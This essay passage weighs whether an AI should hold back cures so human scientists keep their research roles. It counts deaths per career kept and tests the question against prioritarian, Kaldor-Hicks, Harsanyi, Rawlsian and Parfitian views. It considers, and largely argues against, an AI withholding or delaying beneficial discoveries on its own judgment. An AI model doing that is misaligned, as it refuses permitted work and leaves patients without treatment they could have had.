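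Prioritarian weights, which give priority to the worse off, strengthen the case for an earlier date. Suppose a farm worker will die at 50 after a life he rates at 4 out of 10, and a scientist will live to 80 and rate her life at 8. His lifetime total is 200 WELLBYs and hers is 640. A cure would give him 15 more years, or 60 WELLBYs, while losing her research would lower her rating by one point for one year, or 1 WELLBY. Unweighted, his gain is 60 times her loss. One simple weighting compares the square roots of lifetime totals, so that each extra WELLBY counts for less the more a person already has. His gain is then about 100 times her loss.

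The result depends on how one decides who is worse off. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare people's whole lifespans. He rejects comparing only the years they have lived so far, which would favour the young. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The child doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less. In rich countries, comparing whole lifespans probably makes people of around 80 the worst off, since younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the few who are much older have already outlived most others.

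Some people believe that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that age adds little, which would make delay less harmful. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, and it matches the Bible's lifespan of threescore years and ten. In the earlier cancer example, a one-year delay lost 75 million life-years. If half of those 5 million patients were already over 70, and the others would each have lost ten years before that age, the loss would fall to 25 million life-years. At 7 WELLBYs each, that is still 19 times what 9 million researchers would gain if each kept one point of satisfaction for the year. Anyone who holds this view should also give less weight to a 72-year-old professor losing her laboratory.

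Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health. If medicine could restore an old woman's health, he sees no reason why her years should lose their value at 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives even when they are ill, but it doesn't refute the claim that the young simply deserve more help.

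That belief is closer to what ethicists call the fair innings view, which gives priority in health care to people who have not yet had a normal lifespan. It is a reasonable way to choose between patients when there isn't enough treatment for all of them. But when a 75-year-old dies because an AI withheld a drug discovery, no younger patient is treated instead, because younger patients are waiting for the same drug.

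### Could the people who gain pay the people who lose?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a change by whether those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never actually pay. Governments use a version of this test when they add up a project's costs and benefits in money.

Suppose an AI that could cure cancer holds back for a year so that 9 million researchers can keep their work, and 5 million patients die as a result. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, the researchers would owe at least $50 trillion, or about $5.6 million each, for one year of work.

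People who died because of the delay could not collect the $50 trillion. People do accept money in advance for a risk, as miners do when they take higher wages for dangerous work. A one-year delay would give the average person alive about a 1 in 1,640 chance of dying as a result, and the $50 trillion would come to about $6,100 per person. But many of the people who would die in that year already know that they have cancer. For them death is close to certain, and few people would accept certain death for any sum.

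The people who benefit from faster progress could compensate displaced researchers, who would be alive to receive the money. Paying every researcher in the world a bonus of $100,000 a year on top of full salary would cost $900 billion. That is $12,000 for each of the 75 million life-years saved, a little less than the world's average income per person. The German studies of unemployment found that money replaces only part of what people lose with their work. Togelius might say that no bonus would make up for the end of human science, but most people would change careers for enough money.

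The test has a serious flaw when the losers are poor. If it measures gains and losses by what people would pay, a farmer on $3 a day can offer almost nothing for a drug that would save his life, while a professor in Zurich can offer a great deal to keep her laboratory. The test could then come out in her favor even though he would lose far more. The economist Amartya Sen objected to relying on hypothetical payments at all. If the winners do pay, the test is unnecessary, and if they don't, it doesn't help the losers that they could have.

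### Can anyone agree to wait on a patient's behalf?

People can accept a loss that nobody could make up to them. Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist, did so in The Atlantic in June 2026, in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She has more at stake than most people who want AI to progress more slowly. She writes that the risk of breast cancer for carriers of her mutation rises to one in four by the age of 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, got breast cancer at 45. Amodei mentored Pierson before he co-founded Anthropic, and she knows his forecast well.

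She doesn't believe it. She argues that AI does best at things like chess, where a program can play endless games and see exactly how each one ends. Data about cancer are limited, and doctors can't experiment freely on patients. She also thinks that researchers have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data. Now they describe what they want in plain English, so they work much as professors do. She is enthusiastic about this kind of weak automation.

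Pierson's other reason is that institutions aren't ready. She describes how Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 and, fearing that someone might use it to make biological weapons, stopped it from answering most basic biology questions. That made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Days later the American government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. According to AI Brief, Pierson would wait longer for medical gains if slower deployment gave society more time to deal with work, inequality, surveillance, war and meaning.

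Only part of this is an argument for restraint. Meaning is the item on her list closest to Togelius's worry. She says she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were all it did. She has agreed to a delay for safety and some time for society to adjust, but probably not to an AI that withholds a cure.

Even if she had, she could accept the risk only for herself. Surgeons have already removed her ovaries, and she knows about her mutation, so she can have regular scans. A woman whose cancer has spread to her liver has no such protection and little time. Pierson could fairly reply that she is only arguing for a policy, as any citizen may, and that every policy on medicine or road safety puts some people at risk without asking each of them. But the people put at risk by a speed limit also get faster journeys, while patients who wait for a cure so that human scientists can look for it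 get little in return.

A vote wouldn't settle the matter either. The 5 million people who would die from a one-year delay are fewer than one in 1,600 of the world's population, so a vote to wait could pass by a huge majority even if all of them opposed it. Developing a cure leaves more room for disagreement, because patients who object to a drug discovered by a machine can refuse it, while patients who want the drug can't opt out of a decision not to develop it.

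Some patients might want to wait until a person understood the cure. In *Terrence Tao does not understand cancer medicine*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad attributes a similar view to the mathematician Terence Tao. Prasad replies that doctors still argue about how docetaxel, a common chemotherapy drug, works against prostate cancer. If an AI's treatment passed a large randomised trial, he writes, not one patient would turn it down, even if nobody knew why it worked. He offers no survey, and "not one" must be wrong, because some people refuse proven treatments today. But his examples show that patients routinely accept drugs that nobody fully understands. Wanting an expert to understand a drug is also different from wanting an expert to have discovered it, and experts can study a drug while patients take it.

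### Choosing without knowing your place

Pierson knows she carries a mutation, and Togelius knows he is a scientist. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a fair choice is one a person would make if she had an equal chance of being anybody. She would then choose whatever gave her the best life on average.

A person's chance of dying of cancer is about 1 in 6, far higher than the chance of ever being a researcher, which is roughly 1 in 430, though both figures need some care. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reports that UNESCO counted 8.8 million scientists in 2018, or about one person in 870. That is the share of people doing research at one moment. If a research career lasts 30 years, 9 million posts need about 300,000 new people a year. About 130 million people are born each year, so roughly 1 in 430 would be a researcher at some time.

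The other figure is cancer's share of all deaths, which Sung and colleagues put at 17 per cent in 2021. Since everyone dies of something, this share is a rough guide to the lifetime risk of dying of cancer. The risk of dying of cancer before 75 is lower, about 1 in 9 for men and 1 in 13 for women, ignoring deaths from other causes.

Lifetime risk is the wrong comparison for a short delay. The table shows the chances for a person who could be anyone, under a one-year delay and under a lifetime without the AI's cure. It assumes, as before, that the cure would prevent half of cancer deaths and give each patient 15 more years. It also assumes that restraint protects researchers in every field.

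| | One-year delay | A lifetime without the cure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying because of restraint | 1 in 1,640 | 1 in 12 |
| Chance of keeping research work because of it | 1 in 910 | 1 in 430 |
| Average loss of life | About 3 days | About 15 months |
| Average gain in research work | About 10 hours | About 25 days |

With a one-year delay, someone who doesn't know which role she will have is more likely to be a researcher than a patient who dies. Restraint still looks like a bad choice for her, because the patient loses fifteen years of life and the researcher keeps only one year of work, which she could partly replace with something else.

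Harsanyi's test is more favorable to restraint than Scanlon's or Voorhoeve's in one way, because a person who might turn out to be anybody can weigh a small, certain loss against a small chance of dying, as people do whenever they drive somewhere for pleasure. If she would dislike living in a world where machines make the discoveries, she could sensibly accept some risk to avoid it. The risk from a one-year delay is about five times an American's yearly risk of dying in a road accident. Some people would accept that to keep science human, though probably not many, and they would have to accept it again for each further year of delay.

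The philosopher John Rawls thought it wrong to gamble with a whole life in this way. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be or how likely they were to be anyone in particular. He argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position they might end up in. A child who dies in extreme poverty, or a woman who dies of cancer at 30, is worse off than any displaced scientist, so by this reasoning people behind the veil would not choose restraint.

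Rawls also offers supporters of restraint an argument. He thought that people behind the veil would not trade basic liberties, such as the vote and freedom of conscience, for more income, and that self-respect was perhaps the most important good. People behind the veil might well reject a society that met everyone's needs but gave people no say in anything. But nobody loses a vote when an AI finds a drug, and taking part in medical discovery isn't one of the liberties Rawls had in mind. He also left serious illness out of his theory at first, so applying it to cures goes beyond what he wrote.

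### Who loses if AI doesn't hold back

Progress at full speed also harms people, many of them poor. Longreads' *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs* (2026) introduces an article by Josh Tyrangiel in The Atlantic, which warns that AI could compress years of change into months and affect roughly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide. The speed matters as much as the number of jobs affected. If people work for forty years, about one worker in forty retires each year, so an occupation can shrink by a quarter in a decade without anyone being dismissed. If it shrinks by a quarter in six months, most of those who leave are in the middle of their careers.

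Countries that depend on selling their labour have the most to lose. The UN Statistics Division reports that in Central and Southern Asia, manufacturing output per person rose by 41.6 per cent between 2015 and 2024, while the share of workers employed in manufacturing fell by one percentage point. In sub-Saharan Africa, output per person fell by 8.9 per cent. The division lists automation as only one of several causes, alongside sanctions, war and changes in supply chains. Still, rising output without a larger share of factory jobs is a bad sign for countries that hoped to grow rich through manufacturing, as South Korea did.

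A prioritarian should give poor workers who lose their jobs to AI the same extra weight as poor patients. If AI takes a seamstress's job in Dhaka, she loses a wage that she can't easily replace, and she was much worse off than a displaced biologist to begin with. The people who gain could still compensate her, unlike a patient who dies waiting for a cure, but rich countries could already end most extreme poverty for under half a per cent of world income and have not done so. Her case supports keeping AI out of some factories for a while, but not out of cancer research, where the jobs at risk belong mostly to well-paid people.

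Many workers have little control over their working lives. A man who picks fruit for a fixed price per crate doesn't choose his hours, his methods or what happens to the fruit. He will never join the search for a cancer cure, so the disease is only a danger to him. If machines made the discoveries and he had better health and a higher income, he would probably be freer than he is now. He could leave a bad employer or keep his daughter in school. Keeping progress at human pace would therefore leave him with less agency.

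But the fruit picker takes pride in things, has ambitions for himself or his children, and may not want to be a well-fed dependant any more than a scientist does. Robots also threaten the bargaining power he has because he can refuse to work. Pickers who strike at harvest time can force a farmer to negotiate, but a farmer with robots can ignore them. If he loses that power and has no savings, he could end up with less control over his life than before. This danger comes from robots in the orchard, though, and keeping AI out of medicine would not prevent it.

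### People who have not been born yet

Togelius fears for the students who filled the room at NeurIPS, but a permanent end to human science would mostly affect people who have not been born yet. If restraint kept AI out of medicine for thirty years, and AI would otherwise have prevented 16.5 million deaths a year throughout, about 495 million more people would die. Most of them are already alive today, because the diseases nobody can yet treat mainly kill people over 30.

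What future people would gain depends on whether the restraint ends. If the AI took over after thirty years, a girl born in the thirty-first year would have no better chance of becoming a scientist than if nobody had ever held it back. If the restraint continued for good, she might have that chance, but she would also have roughly a one in four chance of dying earlier than she needed to, because 16.5 million is about a quarter of the deaths in a year. The earlier figure of one in eight was lower because it divided the same deaths by births, which are still about twice as numerous as deaths. Present people's sacrifices give future people roles only if the years of restraint produce something that lasts, such as institutions that keep people in charge after the AI goes to work. Earlier generations have made sacrifices like that, for example in wars of independence, but many of those who fought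 had volunteered, which the patients would not have done.

Counting future people's losses also raises a problem that Parfit made famous. Any large change in how people live alters who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or so, almost nobody alive in a world where AI did the research would have existed in a world where it held back. A woman born in 2130 into a world without human scientists could regret their absence, but she couldn't say that restraint would have given her a better life, because somebody else would have been born instead. By contrast, a man who dies of cancer in 2035 while an AI holds back is an identifiable person who was harmed.

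Parfit thought a choice could be wrong even if it was worse for nobody in particular, for example if it led to people with much worse lives instead of different people with better ones. Supporters of restraint can make that argument, but they have to show that life in a world without human science would be worse overall, even though people there would be healthier, richer and longer-lived. Someone who has always lived in such a world may not miss human science, just as few people today mind that they can't navigate by the stars.

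## Can people keep the work without the delay?

People might be able to keep some research work and still get cures quickly. *Automating science* advises anyone who discusses automating research to say exactly which parts machines would do and which parts people would do. The five arrangements below divide the work differently, and patients wait much longer under some than under others.

### AI as a tool, with people leading

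Togelius would accept AI as a tool, which he calls weak automation. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants a similar limit on AI in general. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he asks governments to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad abilities and superhuman intelligence. Such a rule would allow a program that designs molecules better than any chemist but does little else, and ban one that could also choose its own projects and pursue them for months. Aguirre expects AI tools to revolutionise medicine and make experts more effective instead of replacing them.

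Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that research on gene therapy and cancer vaccines can continue without superintelligence, and that narrow AI can speed it up. They concede that a smarter-than-human AI could find cures far faster, but argue that a superintelligence built in a rush would kill the patients who would otherwise die from the delay. That argument doesn't apply to a safe AI, so their concession matters most here.

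They also suggest preserving the brains of people who die, so that future medicine can revive them. If this worked, a delay would make patients lose time instead of their lives. But nobody has ever revived a preserved brain, and few patients in poor countries could expect to have their brains preserved.

The earlier middle estimate gives a rough idea of the delay that remains when people lead. An AI in charge of the research would cure a disease in about 18 years, after one failed drug. If people spent an extra year on each of the two drugs to understand and question the AI's proposals, the cure would come two years later. If they overruled the AI once and tested a drug that failed, it would come about seven years later. Scientists could avoid the longer delay by always accepting the AI's choices, but then they would hardly be leading the research.

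Chess suggests that this arrangement may not last. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, teams of people and computers still played better than computers alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament in which grandmasters could also use computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules them usually chooses a worse move.

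Something similar may be happening in mathematics. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a magazine's account of Terence Tao's hopes for "big mathematics", in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. But AI may soon be able to do most of the creative parts too. According to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*, the best systems solved a few of the unpublished research problems in a test called First Proof in February 2026, six or seven out of ten in June and nine out of ten in October.

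People would then need rules to keep their roles, and those rules would have to cover how they use AI as well as which AI they can buy. In *Where we're at*, Togelius (2026) describes asking an AI coding agent to come up with an idea for a paper, run the experiments and write it up without stopping. Programmers use the same product as a tool, but his request made it a replacement. A laboratory that made the same request about a drug could overtake one where people led, so competition would push both towards strong automation.

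### AI does the urgent work and leaves the rest

An AI could work only on disease and hunger and leave astronomy, history and pure mathematics to people. Millions of researchers would keep their roles, and taking another decade to settle the age of the universe would cause no deaths. But medicine also benefits from discoveries in other fields, which economists call a spillover, so slower progress in those fields could delay cures.

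Wilhelm Röntgen was studying electrical discharges, not medicine, when he discovered X-rays in 1895. Doctors were using them within months. If physicists had found them five years later, patients with broken bones would have gone without X-rays for about five more years.

Other discoveries go unused for a long time. In 1917 the mathematician Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from measurements along lines passing through it, which is what a CT scanner does. Doctors first scanned a patient in 1971. Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, had worked out the mathematics without knowing of Radon's paper, so patients would probably have lost nothing if Radon had published ten years later.

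Keeping AI out of a field delays cures when medicine is ready to use a result from that field that nobody has found yet. This would happen more often if AI did medical research at full speed, because it would run through the existing results in physics and mathematics much sooner. Reserving computing research for people would delay cures even more, since better computing also improves the AI that does the medical research.

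One remedy is to let the AI solve a problem in a reserved field whenever a medical project needs the answer. This would have helped Cormack, who knew what he was looking for, but it would not have led to the discovery of X-rays, because no doctor could have known to ask for them.

### Mathematics as a test case

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About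 42 per cent of the main results have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

The release threatens many roles. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a September talk in Berkeley at which the mathematician Ken Ono, who now works for an AI company, warned students that their profession might not exist when they graduated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns which problems are hard for computers even to solve approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, has been trying to prove it for as long as he has known her.

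It is much harder to find a patient who would have suffered if OpenAI had left these problems alone. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. One is a faster Fourier transform, the calculation MRI scanners use to turn signals into pictures. Based on the running time he quotes, the new method would cut the computing time for a million measurements by less than one part in a trillion. But he is confident that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would eventually find practical uses for some of them. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also suggests that AI's progress in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine.

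Mathematicians have asked for restraint. An independent group that OpenAI consulted had told AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, partly because laboratories with better AI would leave everyone else behind. Opening the models to everyone would answer that complaint. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned the release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for this work, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

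In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had given a broader reason for restraint, one that would apply even if every proof were correct. In their letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, they say that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that mass-produced answers could destroy the ground from which new ideas grow.

Aaronson supports pressing AI companies to behave better, but he thinks asking them not to solve open problems is untenable. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that leaving the problems to mathematicians serves their careers rather than the public. The Fields medallists do offer a reason based on the public interest, but it better supports clear explanations and time to absorb the results than leaving problems unsolved.

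His other objection is that nobody could enforce such a rule, because anyone with a chatbot subscription will soon be able to do the same. This is a serious problem for any plan to reserve fields for people. A government could keep AI out of drug discovery fairly well, because a drug needs laboratories, volunteers and a regulator's approval. Keeping AI out of mathematics would be harder, because a proof needs only a computer, yet a delay there would harm few patients.

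### Restraint with an end date

An AI could leave research to people for ten years before starting its own. People could finish what they had begun, and students could choose their careers knowing what was coming. Some researchers already feel such a deadline. Quanta Magazine describes how a mathematician named van Doorn decided he had to finish his projects while he was still better than AI if he wanted them to be his own. He then made progress on a problem from 1981 without AI's help.

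The arrangement would help drug developers much less. Developing a drug usually takes longer than ten years, so anyone who started on one during the ten-year period would know that the AI would probably overtake the project. Researchers might abandon long projects well before the date. If careers last thirty years and their start dates are evenly spread, about a third of today's researchers would retire during the ten years, and the rest would still lose their roles later.

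Every cure the AI would have found also arrives ten years late, and the wait could grow, because end dates get pushed back. Britain brought back income tax for three years in 1842 and still has it. Patients who knew that an AI could cure them would press the government to keep to the date, but researchers would have a strong reason to ask for more time. Aguirre would set conditions instead of a date, allowing more independent AI only once people understood it and could govern it safely, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately decided to. No institution can make that decision, so the restraint could easily become permanent.

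### AI discovers while people test, choose and deliver

In medicine, an AI could find the drug target and the molecule, then hand them over to people. Doctors would run the trials, regulators would judge the results, and nurses would give the treatment. Voters or their representatives could choose which diseases came first. This work would affect the outcome, because a badly run trial can cause a good drug to be abandoned. *Automating science* also points out that a new treatment makes no difference until a practising oncologist trusts it.

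If AI found new molecules and people ran the trials, very little delay would remain, because patients would have to wait for the trials no matter who found the molecule. Keeping people in charge of the trials doesn't delay treatment as long as the limit is the time it takes to see whether patients get better. If an AI learned to run trials much faster than people could, the conflict between keeping people's work and treating patients sooner would return.

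People can keep the work without the delay more easily in medicine than in mathematics. A trial can show that a drug works even if nobody understands it, whereas people who check a proof have to follow it. Moshkovitz could not read the manuscript on the Unique Games Conjecture without asking OpenAI's own model, Astra, to assemble claims from all over the paper. When a proof exists in Lean, a computer does the checking too, which leaves mathematicians to understand the results and decide what to ask next. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, is happy with this prospect and calls the results a gift, according to Marketplace's *What it means when AI helps solve complex math problems* (2026). He expects people to change their training so that they can work alongside AI.

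The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Daniel Litt, another mathematician, fears human expertise could disappear. Medicine faces a milder version of this risk, since doctors who have never discovered anything might be worse at spotting a badly designed trial. Universities could reduce this risk by having students work through old discoveries, much as medical students dissect bodies even though human anatomy is already well understood.

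The arrangement doesn't protect what Togelius cares about most. A doctor who enrols patients in a trial does important work, but someone who went into science to have ideas would need another reason to stay.

### Science as a pastime

AI could do all the research while people did science for its own sake, as they play chess. Chess has done well since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Millions of people play it online, and spectators still follow the human world championship although a phone can now beat the champion. But not every player adapts. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019, three years after losing to a computer, and said that AI could not be defeated.

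If the AI published every cure at once, patients would lose nothing, and people could still choose not to look at the answers. Some mathematicians have made a stricter promise. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics has over 1,000 members, who pledge not to work with AI companies or use chatbots to write papers. The strictest members, whom the association calls vegans, use no AI in their research. They bear most of the burden of that choice themselves.

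Togelius rejects the comparison with chess. A chess player wants to win, and nobody else needs her moves, but Togelius wants research to add to what humanity knows. A hobbyist who rediscovers what a machine found last year adds nothing to that knowledge.

Pay is another problem. *Automating science* notes that science began in the sixteenth century as a leisure activity for people who were rich or had a sponsor, and that governments now fund it for economic growth and to guide policy. If machines could provide both, few governments would keep paying nine million researchers, and science could become like chess, which only a small number of people play for a living.

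### Deaths for each career kept

The table compares the arrangements over thirty years, using assumed numbers. As in the earlier example of cures for many diseases, an AI working at full speed would prevent 16.5 million deaths a year. A career means thirty years of work for one researcher, so ten years of work for three researchers also counts as one career.

| Arrangement | Effect on cures (assumed) | Extra deaths | Careers kept (assumed) | Deaths per career |
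|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in any research, for comparison | None arrive for 30 years | 495 million | 9 million | 55 |
| AI as a tool, with people leading | 3 years late | 50 million | 6 million | 8 |
| AI does only the urgent work | 5 per cent of the benefit lost | 25 million | 6 million | 4 |
| Restraint for ten years | 10 years late | 165 million | 3 million | 55 |
| AI discovers; people test, choose and deliver | 6 months late | 8 million | 3 million | 3 |
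| Science as a pastime | No delay | 0 | 0 | None |

An end date reduces the total number of deaths but not the number per career. The ranking of the other arrangements could easily change. If having people lead delayed cures by ten years instead of three, using AI as a tool would cause about 28 deaths per career. If 20 per cent of the medical benefit depended on reserved fields, leaving those fields to people would cause about 17 deaths per career.

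If AI were kept out of mathematics alone, the number of deaths would depend heavily on how much mathematics contributes to medicine. Suppose there are 100,000 research mathematicians and AI stays out of their field for thirty years. If one in a thousand of the lives AI could have saved were lost as a result, that would be 495,000 deaths, or about five per career. If it were one in a hundred, there would be about 50 deaths per career, almost as high as the rate for keeping AI out of all research. Because few people work in mathematics, even a small effect on medicine means many deaths for each career protected.
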